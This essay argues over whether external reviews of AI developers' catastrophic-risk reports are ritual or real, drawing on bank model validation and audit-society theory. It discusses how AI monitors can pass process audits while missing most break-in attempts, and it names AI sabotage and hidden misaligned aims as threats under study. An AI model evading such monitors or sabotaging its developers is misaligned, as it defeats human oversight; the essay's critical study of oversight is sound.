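# Validation as ritual: the audit-society critique of AI risk review

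## What an AI risk review is and what it is accused of

An AI risk review is an outside check on a company's argument that its AI systems pose little danger. Critics argue that reviewers can complete this check and reassure its readers without reducing the danger, even when everyone involved is diligent and honest.

Companies that build the most capable AI systems have begun to publish their own assessments of whether those systems could contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls its assessments risk reports and has shown several to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, acknowledges that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for such reviews and describes the company's own attempts as an experiment.

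Banks have faced a similar problem for much longer. Someone at a bank builds a calculation that large decisions depend on, and someone else has to check whether it can be trusted. Critics of AI review draw a good deal on that experience.

### How banks validate their models

To a bank regulator, a model is a method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into numerical estimates, such as how likely a borrower is to default or how much a trading desk could lose on a bad day. For fifteen years the standard American text on checking models was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers call SR 11-7. It was issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The guidance warns that a model may contain errors, or that people may use a sound model for something it was never fit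 to do.

Model validation is a bank's independent check that a model is sound and performs as expected, and that its users stay within its limits.

To assess conceptual soundness, the validator examines the model's design. The validator reads the developer's documentation, asks why the developer chose these variables and data, and compares the approach with alternatives. The validator also changes the inputs slightly to see how much the output moves, because a large swing suggests an unstable model. The validator can do most of this work before the bank starts using the model.

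Ongoing monitoring starts once the model is in use. Staff check that the data are still complete and that nobody has changed the code without approval, and they watch for new products, customers or market conditions that the developer did not have in mind. They count how often users override the model's output, since frequent overrides suggest that the model needs rebuilding. They also compare its estimates with those of other models, which bankers call benchmarking. A benchmark is only another prediction, though, and the Federal Reserve and OCC warned that a close match could give a bank "a false degree of comfort".

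Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what actually happened. Its best-known form is back-testing, in which the bank compares forecasts with results from a period that the developer did not use to build the model. If a model estimates that a trading desk will lose no more than $10 million on 99 days out of 100, losses should exceed that figure two or three times in 250 trading days. If they exceed it ten times, the model is very probably wrong, because a correct model would produce ten or more such losses in only about one year in 4,000, assuming the days are independent. The bank then has a reason to distrust the model that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the theory behind it. Real results are often less clear, and the regulators wanted banks to run several tests, including a check on whether the bad days come in clusters.

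The regulators also cared about who does the checking. Their guiding principle was effective challenge, which means critical analysis by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. In 2011 they broke this down into incentives, competence and influence. A validator has poor incentives if their bonus depends on approving the model, and lacks competence if they cannot follow the mathematics. Influence is the easiest to overlook, because a validator can write an excellent critique that changes nothing. The regulators proposed testing for it by looking for cases in which the bank altered a model, or the way people used it, as a result of validation.

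### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter text, SR 26-2, which they expect to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and the three components of validation, but a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow the guidance. The agencies may still act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. The law firm Davis Polk describes this as a deliberate departure from past practice, since bank examiners had long treated the 2011 text as if it had the force of law.

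The agencies also excluded generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy) from the new guidance because they consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance covers other kinds of AI. Banks must still find suitable controls for the tools it omits, and the agencies plan to ask for public input on banks' use of AI (OCC, 2026). For now, American bank guidance offers no ready standard for validating a large language model, even one that a bank uses, so anyone who cites bank practice as an example for AI developers is arguing by analogy.

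SR 26-2, issued by the Federal Reserve and other agencies, says that the quality of validation depends on the rigour and effectiveness of the review rather than on how the bank organises its risk management. SR 11-7 had already told banks to judge independence by actions and outcomes, while adding that people challenge a model more readily when they stand further from its development. SR 26-2 still requires enough independence for objectivity but puts less weight on the organisation chart. By that standard, an AI company cannot show that a review was good merely by pointing out that outsiders wrote it.

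### The AI counterpart

A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how much risk its AI systems pose. Under its policy, Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. The reports cover catastrophic risk, by which the company means the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Each report must specify the threat models (the particular ways an AI model might cause such harm), present test results on what the AI models can do and how they behave, describe the safeguards, estimate the remaining risk, and explain why Anthropic believes the benefits justify it. The threats include help with chemical or biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend, and research automated so quickly that it could upset international security.

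The sabotage argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August consists of eight numbered claims, several of which rest on subclaims. Claim 3, for example, is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". Anthropic thinks it would probably have noticed if a model had harmful aims that ran through all of its behaviour. Four subclaims support this, based on the company's experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes that researchers designed to be adversarial, the specific training that these models received, and its assessment of how the models behave. Each subclaim alone supports only a verdict of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger verdict depends on how they combine. A reviewer has to ask whether the four lines of evidence are independent or could all fail for the same reason.

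Anthropic's own experts draft the report, and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate. They pass it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body.

External review is an assessment of a risk report, or of safety practices, by an organisation other than the developer. Anthropic says it is working towards making this a regular practice, but its policy requires it only in narrower circumstances. A full review must take place when a report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and when the public version omits so much that outside readers could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. The Trust can also request a review.

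In a full review the external reviewer receives the report within a week of the board and the Trust, with only the redactions that the law or the protection of Anthropic's legal rights requires. Anthropic then asks for public comments within 30 days and expects to spend some time answering questions. The reviewer addresses four matters:

- whether the report contains enough information to assess the risks;
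- how strong its reasoning is;
- where the reviewer disagrees with its key claims, and why;
- what would reduce the risks further.

The reviewer also comments on whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable. On this timetable the comments arrive after the chief executive has approved the report, though Anthropic says it would like external review to finish before the board and the Trust begin their own reviews. Under SR 11-7, a bank's control staff were to have authority to restrict a model's use, whereas an external reviewer of a risk report has to rely on persuasion and publicity.

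The material reviewers see varies a great deal, even for a single report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only the company's internal version of the August report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers another chapter of the same document, drew on a private version and extensive other non-public data. Reviewers also don't have to approve the argument. METR wrote that it agreed with the conclusion of an earlier report but found the evidence inadequate to establish it.

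Access has recently expanded further with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that these evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about it and talk to staff directly. It adds that no standards yet exist for what they should see or how they should report it. The following month, Anthropic gave six METR researchers company computers, office space and access to internal tools, but withheld customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking, where supervisors place resident examiners inside the largest banks to spot risks before they reach the public.

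Anthropic has published the most detailed procedure of this kind among the documents discussed here, but other companies have also taken part in outside assessment. Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which dealt with the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make the general case for outside assessment in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They argue that much of the relevant evidence is legitimately confidential and takes expertise to interpret, so the public cannot judge from published material alone whether to trust a developer. Independent experts could examine the confidential material and make that judgment on the public's behalf. They also name the danger that auditing will "devolve into a checkbox exercise" as an urgent challenge, so advocates of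 auditing share the worry about empty review.

### Why nobody can check the answer

Two of the three components of bank validation apply fairly easily to AI. A reviewer can examine whether the argument in a risk report is sound, and a developer can keep monitoring its systems after release. The third, outcomes analysis, does not apply, at least to the most important conclusion.

A trading model produces a forecast every working day, and when one is bad, the bank usually loses money but survives and learns from it. A claim that AI catastrophe is very unlikely produces no such record, because even if it is badly wrong, most likely nothing happens for a while. Suppose a developer puts the yearly chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and a critic puts it at 1 in 20. The developer then gives a year without catastrophe a probability of 99.9 per cent and the critic gives it 95 per cent, so such a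 year is only weak evidence for the developer's estimate. A catastrophe would settle the matter quickly, but the review exists to prevent one. Ruling out a yearly risk above 1 in 1,000 with the usual 95 per cent confidence, from catastrophe-free years alone, would take about 3,000 of them under unchanged conditions. Developers release new models every few months, so conditions do not stay unchanged for even one year.

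The conclusions of AI risk reports are also hard to check because of how they are worded. The reports tend to describe risk as "low" or "very unlikely", and without a stated rate there is little to score, even in principle. A bank's model produces a number that can be checked against results.

Bank regulators have faced milder versions of this problem. For models with long forecast horizons, the Federal Reserve and OCC recommended early-warning measures that begin soon after a model enters service, but insisted that these could not replace back-testing over the longer period. Where there were no data, they wanted banks to pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell senior management about them and put other controls in place. AI developers have similar partial substitutes. A company can plant misbehaviour and measure how often its monitoring catches it. An incident can show that a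 safeguard failed. Anthropic also undertakes to discuss in each report whether certain deployment decisions made since the last one still seem reasonable. Such evidence can usefully refute a step in the argument, but success at every step that somebody thought to test does not confirm the overall judgement about catastrophe.

The loss is greater because risk reports contain a great deal of expert judgement. In both the 2011 and the 2026 guidance, regulators recommend outcomes analysis as a way to assess the quality of expert judgement in a model, but reviewers of risk reports don't have this tool for the central question.

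That question is left to process review, which checks how somebody reached a risk judgement (the argument, the tests and the documents) without comparing the judgement with what later happened. Process review can be rigorous, as when a reviewer works through a series of connected claims and finds one that is poorly supported. It can also barely examine the danger itself. About once a year, for example, Anthropic commissions a third party to assess whether the company kept its main procedural commitments, and the policy describes the focus of the assessment as "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

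Critics, drawing heavily on the accounting scholar Michael Power's idea of an "audit society", argue that completing a process review mainly reassures people, whether or not it makes anyone safer. Defenders answer that adversarial review, in which the reviewer tries to break the argument, forces developers to state assumptions they would otherwise leave implicit. They add that weak arguments are harder to make when a developer expects a capable critic to expose them.

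## How a check can become a ceremony

The worry that a completed check can reassure people without protecting them is much older than AI risk reports. It grew out of the question of why so many organisations keep up procedures that nobody has shown to work.

### Structures that win approval

Early students of organisations explained formal structure (departments, rules and reporting lines) as a way to work efficiently. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that much of it exists because it matches shared beliefs about what a properly run organisation looks like. Matching those beliefs gives an organisation legitimacy, resources and a better chance of survival. Meyer and Rowan called the beliefs myths because people take them for granted whether or not they are true. Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen (2024), in *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?*, give accreditations,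 econometric techniques and specialised professional departments as examples of what organisations adopt to look rational.

Suppose a hospital sets up a quality department because donors and accreditors expect one. If nurses followed every procedure the department wrote, they might have less time for patients. The hospital can avoid this by keeping the department and letting the wards carry on as before. This gap between formal policy and daily practice is decoupling in its original form. It can happen without anyone lying, since the department does write procedures, the nurses do look after patients, and the organisation chart that visitors see does include a quality department.

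Such a gap lasts only while nobody looks closely. An inspector who spent a week on the wards would see how little the procedures mattered there. Meyer and Rowan therefore expected these organisations to loosen internal control and keep inspection light, with everyone assuming good faith instead of checking.

AI developers fit only part of this description. A company might well write a safety framework and appoint an officer to run it because serious companies are supposed to have such things. But on this theory, it should also want to keep outsiders away from the daily work, and Anthropic has instead shown METR confidential material and given some METR researchers desks. Either the company has less to hide than the theory assumes, or letting inspectors in can be part of the ceremony.

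### When inspection is the ceremony

Michael Power based his account of auditing on the idea that inspection can be partly a performance. In Britain in the 1990s, the word "audit" had spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching, data and the environment. In *The Audit Society* (1997), Power traced this spread to political demands for accountability and control. Governments had delegated decisions to public bodies but still wanted to control them from the centre, and auditing let governments appear to do both.

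An auditor cannot sit in on every operation and every lecture, and examining the system that an organisation uses to monitor itself is far cheaper. In a 1994 chapter, quoted at length in *There is no such thing as audit society* (Maltby, 2007), Power described audits in which this system is "subject to inspection, rather than the real time practices of the auditee".

In second-order checking, the auditor checks that an organisation's controls exist and operate, rather than checking the thing those controls are meant to keep safe. A food inspector who swabs the meat is doing first-order checking, while one who confirms that somebody signed the fridge temperature log every day is doing second-order checking. Reading the log is sensible, and it covers the days when the inspector was elsewhere, but the inspector can't learn from it that the thermometer is broken.

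Once auditors work like this, organisations change in order to pass. A hospital with good doctors and poor records does badly in an audit of records, so it trains the doctors to keep better ones and appoints someone to manage the records. After a while, its managers describe the hospital's performance in whatever terms the records can support. Power called this making an organisation auditable. In his view, auditors are then measuring a performance they have helped to create.

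A check becomes a ceremony when going through it is enough to win approval. Power wrote that submission to audit establishes legitimacy "regardless of the operational substance of audit". People are anxious about hospitals and banks, and the mere fact of an audit gives them what Power called comfort, even if the auditor could never have found the thing they were anxious about.

Power also saw the expectation gap, the difference between what auditors do and what the public thinks they do, as a resource for auditors and regulators. Others saw it as a threat to auditors. Many people expect an audit to uncover fraud or warn of a collapse, while auditors promise much less. The gap lets auditors charge fees that match the high expectations, and it lets regulators point to a high level of assurance that nobody has supplied.

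Failed audits rarely lead people to abandon auditing. After a collapse, people can argue for years over whether the audit was bad or the public expected too much of it, and the usual remedy is more auditing. Power concluded that audit success or failure "is never a public fact". AI developers are even less likely to face questions about a failed review. A bank's collapse at least starts a public argument, whereas a reviewer who overlooks a 1 in 20 risk of catastrophe will most likely never find out.

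Power nevertheless wrote in The Independent in 1994 that audits, often very demanding ones, were needed, and that without strict outside oversight there were strong tendencies towards fraud and waste. He complained that Britain had extended a narrow kind of audit too far and let it displace other kinds of accountability, including local and face-to-face ones.

Brian Pentland watched audit teams at work and reported in *Getting Comfortable with the Numbers* (1993) that they talked about whether they felt comfortable with a figure. No rule specifies exactly when to stop testing, so auditors rely partly on that feeling to decide. They also pass it on to colleagues. A junior tests a balance and initials the working paper, a manager relies partly on those initials, and a partner signs the opinion based on the manager's review.

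Pentland called this a ritual without suggesting that anybody was pretending. A reviewer of a risk report also has to decide when to stop checking. After weeks of prompt, well-informed answers from a developer's staff, the reviewer may feel sincerely reassured, partly by the staff themselves.

### One gap closes and another opens

Meyer and Rowan thought that ceremony survives because inspectors stay away, while Power thought that it thrives under constant inspection. These views are hard to reconcile, because if inspection exposes the gap between policy and practice, decades of auditing should have closed it.

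Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell (2012) argued that auditing tends to close the gap between policy and practice, but that organisations then risk opening a different one. Ramoglou and colleagues explain that organisations in the 1970s could keep policy and practice apart partly because people trusted them. They add that as this trust declined, auditing grew, and legal pressure pushed organisations to do what their policies said. Yet an organisation can do exactly what its policy says and still not achieve the policy's purpose. Bromley and Powell called this means-ends decoupling, and they called the older gap policy-practice decoupling.

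Ramoglou and colleagues studied a development charity working in Asia over time. Donors were worried about how charities managed their money, so the British head office told its staff to report how many people each project had benefited. The Asia office took this very seriously. Staff largely gave up small experimental projects designed for local conditions and repeated projects that produced large counts. They avoided advocacy because its beneficiaries are hard to count. The number of toilets went up, but there was hardly any evidence that people's health improved. "In the books it's a success story", the director for Asian operations told the researchers, but to the staff it was a failure. An auditor who checked only whether the office had followed the reporting policy would have found nothing wrong.

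Both gaps could occur at an AI company. Suppose a developer's policy bars staff from using a new model on the company's own code until the safety team has finished testing it, but a product team in a hurry starts early and nobody stops it. This is policy-practice decoupling, and an auditor can catch it by comparing the date the team started using the model with the date testing finished.

Now suppose the company starts finishing every test on time. The tests check whether the model will explain how to make known pathogens when a user asks in a chat window. Meanwhile, the company has begun selling agents that work for hours with laboratory software, and nobody tests those agents. This is means-ends decoupling, and an auditor who compares dates will correctly report full compliance. Anthropic's yearly check on its procedural commitments could catch the earlier lapse but not this one.

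So auditing can make an organisation more honest about its procedures while drawing its attention away from their purpose. The example of one charity cannot show how often this happens.

Ramoglou and colleagues think policymakers often promote a practice while silently expecting organisations to adopt it only for show, and that trouble starts when someone takes the request literally. They call this the institutional game. On their account, the charity would have done better to report the counts and carry on as before. That advice is reasonable when the required practice does harm, but odd for a check on catastrophic risk. Officials and companies could still play this game with AI review. When they call for it, they may want it to change decisions or only want it to take place, and their public statements would probably read the same either way.

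### The critique as an argument

Two groups of authors have brought this kind of criticism to AI and algorithms in print, though neither was writing about risk reports.

*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) examines the audit rules for large online platforms in the European Union's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act. Under the European rules, the company drafts the benchmarks the auditor will judge it against. An auditor who would have chosen different benchmarks can still give a verdict of "positive with comments". As the company and auditor settle the benchmarks together year after year, the auditor may come to depend on the relationship.

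The auditor may also leave out anything it could not audit, if it explains why. Terzis and colleagues expect auditors to do this with the questions that matter most, such as a platform's effects on society. These questions need open-ended, inventive enquiry, while audit firms prefer methods they can repeat for every client. When the rules were in draft, Booking.com objected that they required "reasonable assurance", a standard that auditors in other fields generally reserve for highly quantitative subjects. That objection, if fair, applies even more strongly to assessing the chance of an AI catastrophe.

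Terzis and colleagues add that auditors' own worldviews shape their audits. Their examples include METR, which at the time tested whether AI systems could copy themselves and survive on a cloud server, and a commercial tool that tested for fairness and privacy. Each would miss most of what the other tests for. But the paper appeared as the European rules were taking effect, so much of it forecasts auditors' behavior rather than documenting it.

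Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu, in the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), warn of "audit-washing", in which a company takes credit for an audit that was too weak to find the company's problems. Their best example is Google's privacy assessment. The US Federal Trade Commission often requires a company that settles a privacy case to obtain an outside assessment, and the assessor measures the company against the company's own goals. Google's assessment suggested perfect compliance, but during the same period courts ruled against Google several times, including in cases that suggested it had broken federal wiretapping law.

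Goodman and Trehu's longest example, which is rather different, is the civil rights audit that Facebook, now Meta, commissioned in 2018. The auditors' final report, from 2020, ran to 89 pages of often severe criticism and called some of the company's decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights". The chief operating officer promised to adopt more of the proposals but not all of them, and nobody could make the company go further. Goodman and Trehu treat this as a warning about audit-washing too, but the weakness here was the auditors' lack of influence, since they did find problems and did not reassure anyone much.

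Nobody mentioned so far makes the whole case against reviews of AI risk reports. The argument below combines their work and fills in the missing steps.

1. Nobody can compare the central conclusion of a risk report with what later happens, at least in time to be useful. This is an inference from the nature of catastrophes. Terzis and colleagues and Goodman and Trehu mostly discuss harms that people can observe, such as discrimination and illegal content.
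2. Reviewers therefore concentrate on documents, test results and systems of control. Power argued this about auditing in general, and Terzis and colleagues expect something similar from platform auditors. Its extension to risk reports is an inference.
3. Developers learn what reviewers look for, help to set the standard and shape their work to meet it. Terzis and colleagues argue this about platforms. For risk reports it is an inference, though a short one, since a developer such as Anthropic writes the policy that it reports against.
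4. A developer can therefore get a favourable review while its systems remain dangerous. Goodman and Trehu argue that poor audits can hide faults in AI systems, and Google's privacy assessment lends them support. For catastrophic risk this is an inference.
5. People who hear about the review feel safer because it took place, whatever the reviewer was able to find. Power argued this about audits, and Goodman and Trehu make the same claim about AI audits under the name of false assurance. They rely on cases rather than on measurements of what readers believe.
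6. Feeling safer, people press less hard for measures that would do more, such as delaying a release or passing a law. Goodman and Trehu come close to this when they write that inadequate audits can create a "permission structure" around badly designed AI. The application to decisions about the most capable models is an inference.

According to the audit-society critique, external review of risk reports reassures people without making them safer, and may even leave them in more danger than no review would.

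These steps show that a developer can pass while its systems are dangerous, but not that dangerous developers usually pass. Some bad drivers pass a driving test, but the test still keeps others off the road. To show that review adds no safety, a critic has to show that reviewers hardly ever stop anything that needed stopping. To show that review makes people less safe, the critic also needs evidence about how its audience responds, because false assurance does harm through what people do after hearing it. If a board reads a favourable review and changes none of its plans, the review hasn't made anyone less safe.

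### The White House Accord, layer by layer

A safety scheme can rely heavily on second-order checking, as a recent agreement shows. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that commits each company to four layers of "controls and audits". The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

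Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the wording of all four layers.

| Layer | What each company agrees to do | Object of the check | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Internal controls | Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that the models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways | The models | First-order |
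| 2. Internal team | Empower a team to ensure that the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended and that the company fixes any problems | The controls | Second-order |
| 3. External auditor or evaluator | Have an independent outsider assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended | The controls | Second-order |
| 4. Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the work, receive reports from the teams and auditors, and ensure that the company fixes any problems | Reports about the controls | Second-order, at one further remove |

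Only the first layer requires anyone to examine an AI model, and those examiners work for the company that built it. Outsiders come in at the third layer, where they assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".

Much depends on how an auditor reads those last three words. Suppose a monitor is meant to detect when a model tries to break into another computer system. The auditor could confirm that the monitor is switched on, that its alerts reach a member of staff, and that the staff member deals with them within a day. A monitor that misses nine break-ins out of ten could pass all of these checks. The auditor could instead stage some break-ins and count how many the monitor catches. Either way, the auditor could claim to have done what the accord requires. So second-order checking can test whether a monitor works, but the accord's wording also allows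 checks that don't.

Even the better auditor has no duty to ask whether the company has the right controls. The accord has no counterpart to a bank validator's check of conceptual soundness. Anthropic's policy does require a reviewer to judge the reasoning behind the company's conclusions about risk, but only in the narrow circumstances that call for a full external review.

An analysis in the National Law Review (2026) lists other gaps in the commitments. The signatories set no qualifications for auditors, no tests of their independence, no methods and no duty to publish what they find. They named no agency to supervise the companies and set no penalties for breaking the commitments. They also didn't say what a board committee must do when an auditor reports a serious problem. A single page could hardly have covered all this, but the companies will meet regularly to establish standards and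 best practices, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. For now, then, they will write the benchmarks for their own audits, much as Terzis and colleagues described for online platforms.

Power's readers will also notice how openly the document's signatories talk about comfort. They declare that the four layers together will make companies, customers and the public confident that the technology works as it should. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who welcomed the accord because it "should give people more confidence". This language proves little on its own, since anyone who sets up a good check also wants people to trust it, and the signatories also call the measures critical to a safe future. The trouble is that they have promised the confidence before anybody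 has decided what the auditors will test.

They also wrote that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law. The National Law Review analysis suggests that regulators could then set minimum standards for independence, methods and reporting. But if legislators copied the four layers as they stand, they would require a lot of checking without requiring any outsider to test an AI model.

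### Objections to the theory

Maltby's main complaint is that Power never defines "audit". Power wrote that how people use the idea of audit matters more than what different audit practices "really" are. Maltby replies with the examples of a personal trainer who offers an audit of your muscles and a school project in which Scottish children audit their snacks. If these count as audits, we learn very little from the spread of the word, and if they don't, Power needs to define it.

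This objection applies to AI with some force. People use "review" for METR's reading of one chapter of a risk report, for a check that a company kept to its timetable, and for the work of an evaluator who works in the developer's office. Evidence that one of these is hollow is not evidence that the others are, so a critic has to examine each kind of check and ask how it might fail before calling it a ritual.

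Maltby also objects that Power's history is too short. In the Oldham cotton companies of the mid-nineteenth century, ordinary shareholders served as auditors, and local newspapers printed the audited accounts, which the many small shareholders relied on heavily. By the end of the century, large investors had bought out the small ones, and these new owners preferred inside knowledge and financial controls. Auditing had been useful to the earlier owners even though it was of little interest to the later ones, which counts against the idea that it is ceremonial by nature.

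Another criticism concerns how Power chose his evidence. Christopher Hood and colleagues (2004), whom Maltby cites, studied public management in eight countries and found that the role of audit there had not grown dramatically. They suggested that the theory looked like "a textbook case of selection on the dependent variable", meaning that someone who looks only for audits that went wrong can't learn how common they are. Power had invited the charge by writing that researchers should concentrate on evidence of negative consequences.

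Google's privacy assessment and Meta's civil rights audit are open to the same objection, since Goodman and Trehu chose them as warnings. Maltby gives a contrary example to show that a report can produce unwelcome results even when the company commissions and pays for it. In 1997, the accountants Ernst & Young audited a Nike factory in Vietnam and disclosed lethal dangers to the workers.

Finally, she questions the critics' motives, hearing in their complaints about the audit society "a stifled chorus of fury at being made accountable", chiefly from professors, doctors and civil servants. Even if she is right about them, the charge doesn't fit the AI critics. Terzis and colleagues, like Goodman and Trehu, want companies to face tougher scrutiny, and none of them is complaining about being audited.

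Power has accepted much of this criticism. In a 2022 essay, he gave what he called a self-critical account of the thesis and asked how it should change now that digital technology blurs the line between accounting and surveillance. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) discusses three weaknesses that critics had raised. He had concentrated on Britain, tended to sample on the dependent variable, and offered no theory of the mechanism that keeps auditing going.

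In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, Power (2019) proposes a mechanism that starts with the audit trail, the chain of records that links what people did to the account they later give of it. Staff who regularly build these trails come to treat the resulting figures as the facts of their performance, even when they know how crude the figures are, and they carry the habit into new areas of work. This would explain why auditing survives so much criticism, including from the people who do the paperwork.

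The same mechanism can also do good. Power has moved some way from his earlier position and now holds that accounting and auditing are "not inherently pathological and value-subverting but may be value-enhancing". A value that nobody records is easy to neglect. In an example Power borrows from the accounting scholar Anthony Hopwood, health economists had the idea of a cost of patient care, but hospitals could not act on it as a fact until accountants found ways to record it.

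Something similar could happen with AI safety. Worried engineers at one company might talk over lunch about the possibility that a model hides harmful aims, while another company makes that possibility a numbered claim in a risk report, with evidence and someone who has to defend it. The second company has created paperwork, but it may also have made the worry harder to ignore. Power's model is theoretical, so it does not show which effect is larger. But critics can no longer cite him for the view that auditing inherently defeats its own purpose, because he now writes of trade-offs between the risks and benefits of accounting for values.

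### How to tell a ritual from a working review

A ritual and a working review leave the same documents: a risk report, the reviewer's comments and the developer's reply. Even a careful reader cannot always tell from these which one took place. The difference is whether the reviewer would have noticed a bad argument, and whether the developer would have acted on an objection.

An experiment could answer the first question. Experimenters would prepare two versions of a risk report, one sound and one with a serious flaw, such as four supporting claims that all rest on the same unreliable test. Reviewers who don't know about the experiment would each receive one version. If they approve the flawed version as often as the sound one, their review is a ritual, however hard they worked on it. With an embedded evaluator, the experimenters could also plant a fault in the monitoring itself. They could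 run such a test without waiting for a catastrophe, but they can only plant the kinds of flaw they have already thought of.

Answering the second question means looking at decisions, which is how American bank regulators proposed to test a validator's influence. For AI, the equivalent evidence would be a release that the developer delayed, a safeguard it added or a claim it withdrew after a reviewer objected. A change the company had already planned does not count, and neither does better wording in the next report if the company keeps using the model exactly as before.

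Meta's civil rights audit showed that harsh comments alone do not make a review more than a ceremony. A long run of favourable reviews that change nothing is as consistent with a careful company as with a ceremony, because a developer with a sound argument should get that result. METR found that one of Anthropic's reports reached the right conclusion on inadequate evidence. This finding counts slightly against the ritual view, since a reviewer who was there only to approve the report would have had little reason to criticise its evidence. It would count for more if Anthropic could name a decision it made differently as a result.

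## Backlogs, deadlines and standard tests in bank model validation

A reviewer's chance of noticing a bad argument depends partly on how much time they have. Banks have been checking large numbers of models under deadlines for well over a decade, and some people in the business now call the work a ritual. They also complain of bias and weak leadership, but having too many models and too few people to check them could explain much of what they describe.

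### How a full queue changes the work

A hypothetical bank uses 1,000 models and wants to revalidate each of them every two years, which comes to 500 revalidations a year. Its staff also build 100 new models a year, which must be validated before use, so 600 validations fall due annually. The bank has 50 validators who each work 48 weeks a year, and a thorough validation takes one validator five weeks, so they can finish only 480 a year.

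That leaves 120 undone each year. If the bank retires no models, its inventory grows to 1,200 after two years, and 240 of those, a fifth, are overdue.

A manager who can't hire more validators can either leave the backlog, which will appear on a chart at every risk committee meeting, or cut the time for each validation from five weeks to four. The cut removes the backlog from the chart, but what the bank loses is much harder to see. The cut also won't be enough to keep up for long, because the new models come back for revalidation two years later.

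| Years | Revalidations due per year | New models per year | Total per year | Weeks available for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 500 | 100 | 600 | 4.0 |
| 3–4 | 600 | 100 | 700 | 3.4 |
| 5–6 | 700 | 100 | 800 | 3.0 |

By the fifth year a five-week job has become a three-week job, and at no point did anyone decide that three weeks was enough.

When validators run short of time, they cut investigation more than paperwork or standard tests, because gaps in the investigation are harder to see. Someone will notice a missing signature, an empty section in the report or a skipped standard test, but hardly anyone will notice that the validator didn't build a rival model or visit the trading desk to see how people use the output.

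Managers in this position also tend to write a handbook of standard tests with a pass mark for each. This saves time, lets junior staff do more of the work, and stops validators from treating similar models differently. But it also narrows what a busy validator looks at, and developers who read the handbook can design their models to pass the tests.

Serious findings also create more work. If a validator concludes that the theory behind a model is wrong, the developer has to rebuild it and the validator has to check the new version, which adds to the backlog. A developer can fix missing documentation in an afternoon. A validator facing a deadline therefore has a reason to prefer complaints about documentation, and can fill a long report with them. Reports may then get longer and contain fewer serious findings, even if everything in them is true.

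### Building to a known test

A developer who knows the tests can design a model that passes them and is still bad. This doesn't require cheating.

Suppose, in another invented example, that the handbook relies on one back-test, which a bad model has a one-in-ten chance of passing by luck. If a developer submits the first version they build and it is bad, the test catches it nine times out of ten. A more diligent developer first runs the same test on 20 versions and submits the one that does best. If all 20 are bad and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. Versions of the same model tend to fail together, so the real figure would be lower. Even so, the validator sees only one model and one pass, and that pass is much weaker evidence of a good model than the handbook's author intended.

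Fresh data protect against this only while the developer cannot guess which data and which test the validator will choose.

### What people in the industry report

The bluntest description of all this comes from two consultants at Ernst & Young (EY), Subrahmanyam OV and Surabhi Kashyap. In GARP's *The Art of Running Model Validation in a Bank* (2022), which the Global Association of Risk Professionals hosts, they write that validation is turning into "an annual ritual". A team typically spends four to six months developing a model of medium complexity. Leaders at several banks, they report, now expect validators to finish a lower-tier model in two to three weeks and a higher-tier one in six. (Banks sort models into tiers by how much depends on them and how complicated they are.)

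The consultants describe most of the steps in the invented example. Validation teams shrink while model inventories grow. Developers learn in advance from handbooks which areas the validators will examine, and they aim for the stated measures, sometimes with a model that remains "problematic". Validators faced with machine learning or a vendor's product rely on the developer's own tests. In some cases, the consultants write, the aim is a very thick report that will satisfy regulators without raising any major findings for developers, because rework would take too long.

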